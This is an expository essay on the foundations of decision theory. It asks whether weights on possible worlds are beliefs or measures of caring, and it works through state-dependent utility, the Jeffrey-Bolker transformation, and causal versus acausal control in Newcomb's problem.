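# Anticipation versus caring: whether probabilities over possible worlds express belief, concern or control

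## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. In the standard account, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by a weight, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Most people call the weight a probability and read it as a degree of belief, so a weight of 0.3 on rain means that the agent is 30 per cent confident it will rain. Some writers, notably on the discussion site LessWrong, instead read it as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens if it rains. If they are right, the weight does not explain the everyday feeling of expecting one thing rather than another, and that feeling needs a separate explanation.

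Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the site, sketched such an explanation in 2010, in the comments under *A Proof of Occam's Razor*, a post by the pseudonymous Unknowns. Another commenter had summarized his view as saying that particle physics is the way it is because we care only about the worlds where it is that way. Nesov replied that what we anticipate need not be what we care about. We anticipate worlds with our particle physics, but may well care about worlds with a different one. He wrote that anticipation concerns what we can control, or more exactly the kind of control that evolution, working from the past of this one world, could fit us to expect. Because evolution works through physical causes, it gave us no anticipation of acausal control, which is influence that does not run through an act's physical effects. We can still care about such influence. He concluded that anticipation,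 and with it the physical reality we anticipate, is not fundamental in decision theory. He thought it "more like the concept of hunger", in that people feel hunger and can have accurate theories about it, but those theories don't settle what is good.

The comment is only a few sentences long and asserts more than it argues. It also runs together three questions that come apart on inspection:

- Does the weight on a possible world express belief about that world, or concern for it?
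- What does anticipation track, if it does not simply report the weight?
- Does a theory of choice have to start from the physical world, or does physics come in only through what a particular agent anticipates and values?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone could hold that the weights are simply beliefs and still agree that the feeling of anticipation is a crude product of natural selection. Someone else could hold that the weights express caring, but that a sensible agent cares only about what physically exists, which would make physics the foundation of the theory again.

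### Worlds, weights and values

A possible world is a complete way things could be, from beginning to end. A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that something is true. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. For example, a farmer with a ripe crop can harvest today or wait a day for it to improve. In some worlds a storm tomorrow flattens whatever is still standing, and in the rest the day stays dry.

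| | Storm tomorrow (weight 0.3) | Dry tomorrow (weight 0.7) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest today | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 80 | 56 |

The figures under the two kinds of weather are utilities, and the last column holds the expected utility of each action. In symbols:

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

Here a is an action, w is a world, P(w) is the weight on that world, and U(a, w) is the utility of taking the action there. The sum runs over all the worlds. Harvesting has the higher total, 60 to 56, but it would have the lower one if the weight on the storm fell below 0.25, so the choice depends on both the weights and the utilities.

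In *Three kinds of preference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states the principle that connects this sum to preference: a rational agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the greater expected utility. He notes that economists usually take the agent's preferences as given and treat the principle as an implicit definition of its utilities, and sometimes of its probabilities too. Defining probabilities this way does not yet imply anything about belief. The calculation is also the same whether the probabilities measure belief or concern. A farmer who is 30 per cent confident of a storm and a farmer who gives storm worlds 30 per cent of his concern would fill in the same table and make the same choice.

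A prior is the set of weights an agent has before some piece of evidence comes in. The term is usually relative to that evidence. The farmer's 0.3 is a prior with respect to this morning's barometer reading, but it already reflects years of watching the weather. If we removed the influence of everything the farmer has ever observed, the remaining weights would be based on no evidence. Most of the disagreement over what probabilities mean is about these weights.

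Conditioning, also known as Bayesian updating, is the standard rule for changing the weights when evidence arrives. The agent sets the weight of every world that contradicts the evidence to zero and scales up the rest in proportion until they again sum to 1. The weight of a world w in which the evidence E holds goes from P(w) to P(w)/P(E), where P(E) is the total weight of all such worlds. Suppose the farmer divides the storm weight into 0.24 for worlds where the barometer falls this morning and 0.06 for worlds where it holds steady, and divides the dry weight into 0.14 and 0.56. The barometer holds steady. The remaining worlds have a total weight of 0.62, so the storm's new weight is 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. Waiting now has an expected utility of about 72, so the farmer waits. A falling barometer would have raised the storm's weight to about 0.63 and lowered the expected utility of waiting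 to about 29.

A complete world includes what the farmer does, so each column of the table stands for many worlds, some in which he harvests and some in which he waits. He therefore needs a rule for how the weights should depend on the act he is considering. In evidential decision theory, the agent treats the act as evidence and conditions the weights on it. In causal decision theory, the agent changes the weights only as far as the act would affect what happens. The two theories agree in most ordinary cases but differ where an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. Suppose that low air pressure, which the farmer does not consciously notice, makes him restless and inclined to harvest right away. His waiting would then be good evidence of a dry day, and the weight on a storm, given that he waits, might be only 0.15. On the evidential calculation, waiting is worth 68, which is more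 than harvesting is worth. On the causal calculation, the weight on a storm stays at 0.3 because waiting does not affect the weather, so harvesting is still the better choice.

Schwarz sees no need to choose between the causal and evidential readings of expected utility. Each gives a corresponding notion of preference, and he finds both useful. That works for a theorist who is sorting concepts, but less well for the farmer, who has to choose one action. It also leaves Nesov's claim that anticipation concerns what we can control incomplete, because the claim depends on what counts as control.

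### Four readings of the weight

The commenter who had summed up Nesov's view in the 2010 thread was replying to Wei Dai, and remarked that the view was just like Dai's own explanation of probabilities. Dai is the person most closely associated with updateless decision theory. Its central idea is that an agent should choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, using the weights it gave to possible worlds before observing anything, and then follow that policy. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, asked what these weights mean and went through four answers, all of which he had considered or held at some point.

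On the mainstream reading, only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one. Dai relied on this reading in an earlier post. He now objects that it seems arbitrary which world is real, and that we would have to be very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds are lifeless. He also objects that we have no information about whatever process picks out the real world, and therefore no basis for setting the weights. The objection about luck is the most open to dispute, since nobody could observe a lifeless world from within it. The objection about the process is harder to answer, and a similar problem arises wherever the weights are supposed to describe something outside the agent.

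Alternatively, all possible worlds could be real, and the weights could be beliefs about which of them one is in. Then nothing has to select a single real world. An agent that has observed nothing has no reason to think it is in one world rather than another, but, as Dai says, the weights cannot all be equal. He does not explain why, but the reason is that there are infinitely many worlds, so equal positive weights would add up to more than 1, and weights of zero would add up to zero. A commenter under *A Proof of Occam’s Razor* gave the general result that, however probabilities are assigned to an infinite list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, and however small a positive threshold one picks, all the hypotheses after some point in the list together weigh less than the threshold. Another commenter pointed out that this assumes countable additivity, the usual rule that the weights of infinitely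 many separate possibilities add up to the weight of the whole. So the agent must favour some worlds over others, with no evidence about which to favour.

Another possibility is that some worlds are more real than others, and the weight on a world measures how real it is. This weighting, called an objective measure or informally "reality fluid", exists independently of anyone's preferences. Uneven weights would then reflect a real difference between worlds. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which worlds get more of the fluid, and that before making any observations we know nothing about the process that distributes it. He has the same difficulty with the mainstream reading, on which only one world is real.

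The reading he leans towards also takes all possible worlds to be real, but it treats the weight on each world as a "caring weight", a measure of how much the agent cares about that world. He defends this by looking at how probabilities are used. Standard decision theory multiplies them by utilities, so any number that scales how much each world counts can fill that role. A commenter under the post recommended the same approach to other puzzles of this kind, with ordered pairs as the example. Set theorists can define the pair (a, b) as {{a}, {a, b}}, but many mathematicians regard this as one encoding among several and accept any that has the right properties. By that standard, a caring weight is as good a probability as any for making choices.

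Dai grants that which worlds to care about may seem just as arbitrary as which worlds are real, but he thinks this matters less because he is "allowed" to have arbitrary values. Someone who claims that one world is more real than another has to explain what makes it so, while a preference for pears over apples needs no such explanation. Dai acknowledges that the caring reading can also be seen as moving a hard problem onto a pile of hard problems called "values", where it may never be solved.

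A general argument about priors underlies all this. The weights an agent has before observing anything should represent total ignorance, but Dai sees no way to specify them without including some information that anyone could find by inspecting them. His example is a universal distribution, which assumes that the history of the world is the output of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, given a tape of random symbols as input. Worlds that a short program can produce then get more weight. But there are many universal machines, and a program that is short on one may be long on another, so the weights carry information about which machine was used to define them. This raises the question of where that information came from.

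Dai considers the reply that we know something before we observe anything, because evolution built useful information into our genes. He thinks this only moves the problem to an earlier prior. We can trust a prior from our genes to the extent that evolution approximates a process of conditioning on evidence, and then what we call our prior is roughly the result of that process. The process itself had to start from a prior, which would again have to represent total ignorance.

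The argument is that arbitrariness is unavoidable and is least of a problem for the caring reading. Dai adds that this reading fits well with updateless choice. He regards ordinary expected utility with conditioning as an approximation to updateless choice that works in most situations. Neither point shows that people have been expressing how much they care when they state a probability. One commenter rejected the whole inquiry, arguing that probability is a fancy way of counting outcomes, that randomness is only our inability to predict any better, and that a theory of real possible worlds adds things to explain without helping anybody reason about dice. That seems right for dice, but it helps less with a prior over entire worlds, where we must first decide which outcomes to count and how heavily to weight them.

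A sharper objection in the same discussion was that the caring reading makes the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist a matter of taste. If no fact settles the weights, why not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything works out as one would like? A defender of the reading answered that people cannot choose their weights for comfort, just as they cannot improve their lives by assigning infinite utility to everything. Somebody who cares about many worlds wants decisions that make all of them better, including those that are going badly. The defender then asked what you would do if a watertight argument showed that all possible worlds are real and that you must decide by how much you care about each. Would you put all your money into lottery tickets, or carry on much as before? The defender argued that anyone who would carry on already cares more about simple,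 orderly worlds than about worlds arranged to please them.

The test is fair, and it shows that the caring reading is compatible with sober conduct. But one reply objected that there would still be a question about what "I" would actually experience. Its writer had tried wishing for things when younger and failed, and the memory of that failure seemed to be evidence about what would come next. This is a point about anticipation, which the caring weight doesn't address, because how much a world matters to someone doesn't predict what that person will see tomorrow. Nesov's 2010 comment addresses this gap by separating the forecast from the caring and tying it to control.

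## Why choices alone cannot separate probability from value

Dai defended the caring reading by pointing out that decision theory uses the weight on a world only to multiply utilities. If that is all the weight does, an observer who studies an agent's choices may be unable to tell how much of the product comes from belief and how much from value. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem for decades, mostly for ordinary bets, and have largely concluded that choices alone cannot separate belief from value. The observer also needs an assumption about the agent's values or evidence of some other kind.

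### Trading probability against utility

Suppose Ruth and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. Ruth gives rain a probability of 0.2, and Ben gives it 0.5. Ben spends most rainy days indoors, so his utilities in rain are a quarter of Ruth's. On dry days, their utilities are the same.

| | Probability of rain | With umbrella (rain / dry) | Without umbrella (rain / dry) | Expected utility with | Expected utility without |
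|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.2 | 8 / 9 | 0 / 10 | 8.8 | 8 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 2 / 9 | 0 / 10 | 5.5 | 5 |

Both take the umbrella. They would also agree about a raincoat, a taxi or any other option, as long as Ben's utilities in rain stay at a quarter of Ruth's. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome varies with the state in which it occurs, a state being whatever the agent is uncertain about, such as the weather. If we allow this, we can take any probability function p and utility function u, choose a positive number k(s) for each state s, and define a new pair:

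q(s) = p(s)k(s)/K

v(a, s) = u(a, s)/k(s)

Here a is an action, and K is the sum of p(s)k(s) over all the states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply q by v, the factor k(s) cancels:

Σ q(s)v(a, s) = (1/K) Σ p(s)u(a, s)

Every action's expected utility therefore changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. For Ruth and Ben, k is 4 on rainy days and 1 on dry days, and K is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Dividing Ruth's totals of 8.8 and 8 by 1.6 gives Ben's totals of 5.5 and 5.

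The choice of 4 was arbitrary. If we set k to 396 in rain instead, the probability of rain becomes 0.99 and Ruth's choices stay the same. We can reach any probability this way except 0 and 1.

People in finance regularly exchange value for probability in this way. Traders often price options using risk-neutral probabilities, which give extra weight to states where money is scarce, and then treat every pound as equally valuable. Suppose an investor thinks a crash has a probability of 0.1, and an extra pound would be worth three times as much to her after a crash as it would otherwise. On small bets she will act like someone who values all pounds equally and gives the crash a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. A trader can use the 0.25 in calculations without believing it, because he has other evidence about crashes, such as how often they have happened.

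This helps Dai's case only up to a point, because choices don't determine the caring weight any better than they determine the credence. Someone who says that Ruth gives 20 per cent of her concern to rainy worlds has to explain why it isn't 50 per cent, with less at stake in each rainy world. Her choices show only how much a difference between outcomes in rainy worlds matters to her relative to one in dry worlds, and that depends on the product of weight and utility.

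### Savage's unique probability

The statistician Leonard Savage seemed to avoid this difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state and assumed that the agent has preferences among all such acts. He proved that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function on outcomes, ranks the acts as the agent does.

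Two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4, restrict how preferences may vary with the state. P3 requires an agent to rank prizes the same way in every state to which she gives some weight. If she prefers wine to beer, she must prefer it both when it rains and when it stays dry, provided she gives some weight to each. P4 requires that her choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize. If she would rather bet on rain than on a home win for the local team when the prize is a bottle of wine, she must also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is a car.

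Ben can satisfy both P3 and P4. Suppose each prize is worth a quarter as much to him in rain as on a dry day. He still ranks the prizes the same way in all weathers, and since rain shrinks every difference between prizes by the same factor, changing the prize doesn't change which event he would rather bet on. An observer who applied Savage's theorem to his choices would conclude that he gives rain a probability of 0.2. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general explanation. P3 requires the utilities in different states to rank the prizes alike, and P4 also requires them to express the same attitude to risk. Their ranges can still differ, so that more is at stake in one state than in another.

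The probability is therefore unique only if utility is the same function in every state. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this assumption a "tacit convention" that the axioms do not imply, and concludes that the probabilities we derive from choices need not represent the agent's beliefs. Baccelli notes that the assumption often describes people poorly. For example, economists who study health insurance have to allow for attitudes to financial risk that change with a person's health.

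Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made a similar criticism in 1990, using bets in two currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen next year. A trader thinks the two rates are equally likely, and she values every dollar the same at either rate. To her, 200 yen is worth two dollars at the first rate and one dollar at the second. She will therefore pay a dollar for a bet that pays 200 yen if the rate is 100, but only fifty cents for a bet that pays 200 yen if the rate is 200. An observer who treats dollars as the prize of constant value finds probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, while an observer who treats yen as the prize of constant value finds 2/3 and 1/3. Each set of bets satisfies Savage's axioms, and each observer has found a "unique" probability. To tell which observer has found the trader's belief, we would have to know which currency keeps its value for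 her.

Frank Ramsey's earlier method, from 1926, has the same weakness. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets it out step by step. The observer first looks for a proposition N that the agent does not care about in itself, such as that the number of stars is even. If she is indifferent between getting prize a if N is true and prize b if it is false, and getting them the other way round, her credence in N must be 1/2. The observer can then use N like a fair coin to place other prizes on a utility scale. To measure her credence in some other proposition X, he finds a prize a that she values exactly as much as a gamble that pays b if X is true and c if it is false. Then:

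Cr(X) = (U(a) − U(c))/(U(b) − U(c))

Suppose we try this on Ben, who has a credence of 0.5 in rain and values any prize a quarter as much if it rains. A prize with utility 1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry is worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to him. A guaranteed prize of utility x is worth 0.5x + 0.5 × 0.25x = 0.625x. The two are equal when x is 0.2, so Ramsey's formula gives Ben a credence of 0.2, not 0.5. The formula assumes that b has the same value whether X is true or false.

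We might try to remove the dependence on the state by describing outcomes more fully. "A picnic in the rain" and "a picnic in the sun" would then be different outcomes, each with a fixed value. But the method may require a gamble that delivers a picnic in the rain if the day is dry, which is impossible. Other gambles are possible, but offering them would change the beliefs we are trying to measure. Schwarz's example is a gamble that yields peace in Syria if the number of stars is even and the ability to play the piano if it is odd. Anyone who really received that offer would have to conclude that one or the other would come about.

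### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a different theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out its axioms. Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. An agent can rank propositions by which she would rather learn is true. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which is the expected utility given that A is true. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of V(A) and V(B), weighted by their probabilities.

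In this theory too, more than one pair of functions can fit the same preferences, even if the agent ranks every proposition. If P and V fit them, then so do

P′(A) = P(A)(cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b)/(cV(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, so that V′ rises whenever V rises and the ranking stays the same. Second, cV(A) + d must be positive for every A that has positive probability, because a negative probability would make no sense. Third, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that is true in every world, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. If c is 0, the probabilities do not change and we only choose a new zero and unit for utility. Any other value of c moves part of the value into the probability.

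A student waiting for an exam result gives passing and failing a probability of 1/2 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1, the probability of passing becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and its desirability 1/1.5 = 2/3. The probability of failing becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its desirability −1/0.5 = −2. On this new description, she is fairly confident of passing and would take failure much harder. Yet learning nothing still has a desirability of 0, and her preferences are all unchanged.

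In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) consider Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal and awaits acceptance, rejection or a request for revision. Applied to Eve, their numerical example with three outcomes gives rejection, revision and acceptance a probability of 1/3 each and utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. The same preferences also fit probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1. Samet and Schmeidler call the second description more "optimistic", because better outcomes are more likely relative to worse ones, and more "content", because the gain in utility from revision to acceptance is smaller. These two changes offset each other, and all the descriptions that fit Eve's preferences lie on a single line from less to more optimistic.

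They also prove that every description must agree on the probabilities within an outcome. Suppose that, if her paper is accepted, Eve does not care who handled it. The probability that Alice handled it, given acceptance, is then the same on every description. The transformation formula gives the same result, since it multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same factor. So preferences fix the relative probabilities of things the agent values equally, and the indeterminacy arises between things she values differently.

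Nesov arrived at a version of the transformation in 2009, a year before his comment on anticipation. He took a finite set of possibilities with positive utilities, rescaled so that their average is 1, and multiplied each possibility's probability by its utility. The products add up to 1, so they form a second probability measure, Q, which he called "shouldness". The expected utility of an event A is then Q(A)/P(A). In this form neither measure has any special claim to be the agent's belief. We can replace them with the mixtures

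P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q

Q′ = βP + (1 − β)Q

and keep the same preferences, provided that α is greater than β and all the new values are positive. It is even possible to use Q itself as the probability, if −1/V then takes the place of utility. The student's utilities of 1 and −1 are equivalent to 1.5 and 0.5, because only the zero and unit have changed. Multiplying these by her probabilities of 1/2 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which are the probabilities on her more confident description.

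Nesov concluded that a prior is part of an agent's preferences, and that we cannot fully solve the problem of choosing a prior without considering the agent's values. Some commenters objected that he had only renamed the product of probability and utility. Their objection has some force, since the algebra does not rule out beliefs that are separate from preferences. His own discussion also shows that preferences constrain the prior. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and b to c, but would rather learn "b or c" than "a or c". This is impossible if the three are equally likely, but it can happen if a is much less likely than b, because "a or c" then mostly means c. An observer who knew these preferences could therefore rule out equal probabilities without knowing any of the agent's utilities.

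Abram Demski later presented a geometric version that he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow from the origin of a graph, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its desirability as the vertical one. The arrow's slope is the event's desirability, so the agent prefers steeper arrows. To combine two events that exclude each other, we add their arrows. We can stretch, shear or rotate the whole picture without changing which arrows lie further anticlockwise, and so without changing the agent's preferences, as long as we don't reflect it. The new horizontal coordinates can serve as probabilities only if none are negative, so every arrow must stay to the right of the vertical axis. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the arrows come arbitrarily close to vertical in both directions, and no rotation is possible. The probabilities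 are then unique, so the ambiguity depends on whether desirability is bounded.

Demski's example shows that a rotation can change an agent's beliefs without changing her choice. A traveller must take the left or the right path. In one of two equally likely worlds, the left path leads to a rich city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. She initially treats both choices as equally likely and independent of which world she is in. Going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right −0.25, so she goes left. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the desirabilities are about 0.97 and 0.29, so she still goes left. But she now treats her choice as evidence about which world she is in. The probability that she is in the world with the village is about 0.75 given that she goes left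 and about 0.31 given that she goes right.

Demski thinks the picture makes it somewhat more natural to see probabilities as a measure of caring. That seems to overstate what the picture supports, since the rotation changes the caring measure as much as it changes the credence. The example also suggests a reason to prefer one description. We can reject the rotated probabilities if we have grounds for thinking that the traveller's choice is no evidence about which world she is in, but we can't get those grounds from her ranking.

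### Agents who can influence the state

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed that we can recover beliefs from choices if the agent can influence the state on which the bets depend. Economists call such influence moral hazard, after the problem insurers face when a policy makes a customer careless about fire. Baccelli quotes Drèze's claim that moral hazard resolves the problem of state-dependent utility, but disputes it.

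To see why influence might help, suppose Ruth and Ben have both left their umbrellas at home and can pay for a service that everyone agrees will halve the chance of rain. For Ruth, the chance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and her expected utility rises from 8 to 9. A bonus that she receives only if the day is dry would have to be worth 1.25 to match that gain, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. For Ben, the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and his expected utility rises from 5 to 7.5, so his bonus would have to be worth 5, since 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Given a choice between the service and a dry-day bonus worth 3, Ruth takes the bonus and Ben takes the service, even though they made the same choices when neither could affect the weather.

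This test works only if Ruth and Ben agree that the service halves the chance of rain. If Ben thought it would only lower the chance from 0.5 to about 0.44, he would value it as Ruth does. A better test finds the point at which each becomes indifferent to the weather. If we promise compensation for rain worth 10 on Ruth's scale, rain and dryness become equally good for her, so she has no use for the service however well it works. The same compensation is worth only 2.5 to Ben, so he still prefers a dry day and will pay something for the service if he thinks it has any effect. If we then raise the dry-day prize by one unit, Ruth needs one more unit of compensation in rain to remain indifferent, while Ben needs four. This difference gives us the factor k, which we can use to work out their probabilities from their ordinary bets.

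Karni builds a formal theory on bets of this kind in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*. In his model, an agent chooses an action together with a bet, and the action may influence the outcomes on which the bet depends. The observer can identify from the agent's choices which bets have the same utility whatever happens, without assuming in advance which prizes have constant value. This yields a unique family of probabilities that vary with the action. Baccelli points out that Karni's observer has to see the actions as well as the bets.

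Baccelli considers an observer who sees only the bets. In his example, a manager decides whether her own employee is promoted, and can also set the chance of promotion for a colleague's employee anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. We offer her two bets on her own employee. Both pay $100 if the employee is not promoted, but if the employee is promoted, one pays $50 and the other pays nothing. She prefers $50 to nothing, yet she is indifferent between the bets because she will block the promotion and collect $100 either way. If we inferred probabilities from her willingness to bet on each event, we would assign a probability of 1 to both promotion and non-promotion for her own employee, and 3/4 to each for her colleague's.

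Baccelli proves that, in simple cases of this kind, the bets of a manager who can influence events are indistinguishable from those of an optimist who cannot. The optimist has several probability functions in mind and judges each bet by the one most favourable to it. A manager who can choose among the same probability functions does the same. We therefore cannot tell from her bets whether she has control over events or is only hopeful about them. Baccelli concludes that moral hazard is not, in general, enough to identify beliefs when utility depends on the state.

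Even an observer who sees everything can also learn only a limited amount from what an agent can influence. The argument works because probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the agent does. The factor of 4 on rain makes Ruth's total 1.6 without the service and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 = 1.3 with it. Rescaling each total to 1 changes the comparison between using the service and not using it, which is how we can tell Ruth from Ben. But suppose Ruth is also unsure whether there will be an earthquake, which she cannot make more or less likely. We can multiply the weight on the earthquake by any factor, and divide her utilities in that state by the same factor, without changing her choices. Her influence over the rain therefore doesn't help us work out how likely she thinks an earthquake is. Similarly, nobody can change the laws of physics through the physical effects of an act, so this method cannot settle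 how much of the weight on worlds with different laws is belief.

A defender of the caring reading could also drop the requirement that the weights add up to 1. If we keep the factor of 4 and do not rescale, Ben's weights on rain and dryness are 0.8 and 0.8 without the service, and 0.4 and 0.9 with it. The service then raises the total for going out without an umbrella from 8 to 9, as it does for Ruth. This would be a strange way to describe belief, because it makes the total probability depend on what Ben does. It is less clear that total concern has to stay constant, though the defender would need to explain why a weather service should reduce it.

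Some writers try to infer beliefs from other kinds of preference. Karni's early work used hypothetical preferences, meaning what the agent would prefer under conditions she does not face. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* compares two sets of axioms for state-dependent preferences. One, by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, requires the theorist to choose an arbitrary auxiliary probability, and the resulting probability may not be unique. The other, which Karni and Schmeidler first designed, gives a unique probability, but it can differ from the standard one even if the agent's preferences look state-independent.

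Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that departures from expected utility can also help separate probability from value. Suppose a cautious agent has several probability functions in mind and judges each bet by whichever is least favourable. If we multiply the weight on each state by a factor k(s), each function must still add up to the same total. If the functions vary enough, this is possible only if k is the same in every state. Mononen proves that we can identify both probabilities and utilities for a broad class of such agents. This method doesn't work for an agent who maximises expected utility with a single probability function.

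Drèze's proposal does not single out one pair of probabilities and desirabilities in Jeffrey's theory, where influencing something is just one more proposition to rank. Suppose the student can revise for her exam or not, and gives each a probability of 1/2. She passes with probability 0.75 if she revises and 0.25 if she does not. The transformation we used before changes these chances of passing to 0.9 and 0.5. It also changes the desirability of revising from 0.5 to 0.4, and of not revising from −0.5 to about −0.67. Her ranking of all propositions stays the same, with revising above not revising, but revising now raises her probability of passing by 0.4 instead of 0.5. The factor in the formula depends on desirability, so attaching a prize to passing can also change the transformed probability that she passes. Drèze's argument excludes this by assuming that the prize has no bearing on the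 state.

Samet and Schmeidler get a unique answer by assuming something similar. They let the outcome in each state vary, as if Eve could consider different ways of matching states with acceptance, revision and rejection. Her judgements of likelihood must stay the same across all of these matchings, and so must her ranking of any two events whose outcomes have not changed. Then only one probability function fits all her rankings, along with one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit. But their utility function also depends only on the outcome, so they too assume state-independent utility, meaning that an acceptance is worth the same to Eve in every state where it occurs.

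### Evidence other than choices

This argument assumes that choices or rankings are the only evidence we have. In practice, we could ask Ruth and Ben about the weather. Ruth would say that rain is unlikely but would ruin her day, and Ben would say that it might well rain but he doesn't much mind. People can mislead us or misjudge themselves, but we have no reason to ignore what they say, or what we know about the forecasts they have seen.

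Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, argues for treating probability and utility as prior to preference and using them to work out which preferences an agent ought to have. On the orthodox view, having a certain probability just means having preferences that fit it. Easwaran objects, as Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg had before him, that nothing in a theorem like Savage's shows that the probability we construct from preferences is the agent's degree of belief. Many philosophers also hold that the standards for belief come from the aim of getting at the truth, and Easwaran finds it hard to see how inconsistent preferences would bear on that aim. He claims only that his approach has advantages, not that he has refuted the orthodox view.

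James Joyce, whose work on accuracy Easwaran draws on, evaluates credences by how close they are to the truth. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability it gives to rain and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who always says 0.2 has an average error of 0.16, and one who always says 0.5 has an average error of 0.25. By this measure, which doesn't involve the umbrella, Ruth's probability of 0.2 is the better forecast, even though Ben's combination of probability and utility leads to the same decision.

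Schwarz's textbook adds a complication for either view. Even if beliefs are real mental states that cause behaviour, nobody has small numbers written in their head, so we still need to say which facts about a person make it right to describe her credence in rain as 1/2 rather than 3/4. These facts may include her choices, the evidence she has had, what she expects and what would surprise her. But the same is true of concern. How upset Ben would be by a soaking is a fact about him that we could discover without watching him choose an umbrella.

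For the weather, then, there is good reason to distinguish belief from concern even when choices do not. The distinction is harder to justify for a prior over complete worlds. Ruth can compare her forecasts with a record of wet and dry days, but no one has a record of how often worlds with different laws turn out to be real. If we asked her how likely she thinks such a world is and how much she cares about it, she might give two different numbers, but we could not score her probability as we score a weather forecast.

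## Causal and acausal control: one kind of influence or two

Causal control is influence through the physical effects of an act. For example, the weather service that Ruth and Ben could pay for would bring about a dry day by physical means. When Nesov tied anticipation to control, he meant causal control.

Later in the 2010 thread he distinguished two other kinds. Logical control is the influence a decision has because other facts depend on the output of the same decision procedure. If a rival has worked out what you will do by going through your reasoning, her plans depend on its conclusion, even if she made them before you began to think. Nesov described this as deciding how your own possible world will turn out. Cross-world control is a decision's influence on outcomes in another possible world. In the thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, for example, paying after a coin lands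 one way benefits the agent only in the world where it landed the other way.

Nesov used "acausal" only for influence between worlds, which he regarded as one way logical control can happen. He thought logical control could reach any concept, including the utility of all possible worlds taken together. The commenter he was correcting admitted that he could never remember the terms, and used "acausal" for any winning behaviour that causal decision theory doesn't seem to recommend. "Acausal control" is used here in the looser sense, which is handier, to cover both logical and cross-world control.

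### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick first published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and it is still the standard test of whether a decision can matter apart from its physical effects. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows he is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and that nothing she does now can change what he did.

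| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows evidential decision theory conditions the weights on her act. The opaque box has a 0.99 probability of being full given that she takes one box, and a 0.01 probability given that she takes both. If she values money in proportion to the amount, her sums are:

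One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She takes one box. An agent who follows causal decision theory gives a full box the same weight, p, in both sums, because her act has no effect on the contents:

One box: 1,000,000p

Both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever p is. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because one option is better in every state that the agent's act doesn't affect. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a related argument. If the agent could see into the opaque box, she would want both boxes whether she saw a million dollars or nothing. She knows this without looking, so it seems that she should already choose what she would choose if she were better informed.

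Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defends the causal view with a simpler case. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, always hold the same amount of money. An infallible predictor put $100 in each if he expected the agent to take Lefty and $10 in each if he expected her to take Righty. On the evidential calculation, Lefty is worth $90 more than Righty, so an agent who follows it would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A friend who could see inside the boxes would think she was wasting her money, since Righty holds just as much. Gallow thinks she has confused control over her own credence with control over the boxes. Leaning towards Lefty gives her evidence that each box holds $100, but it doesn't affect how much they hold. David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, called this sort of choice "an irrational policy of managing the news".

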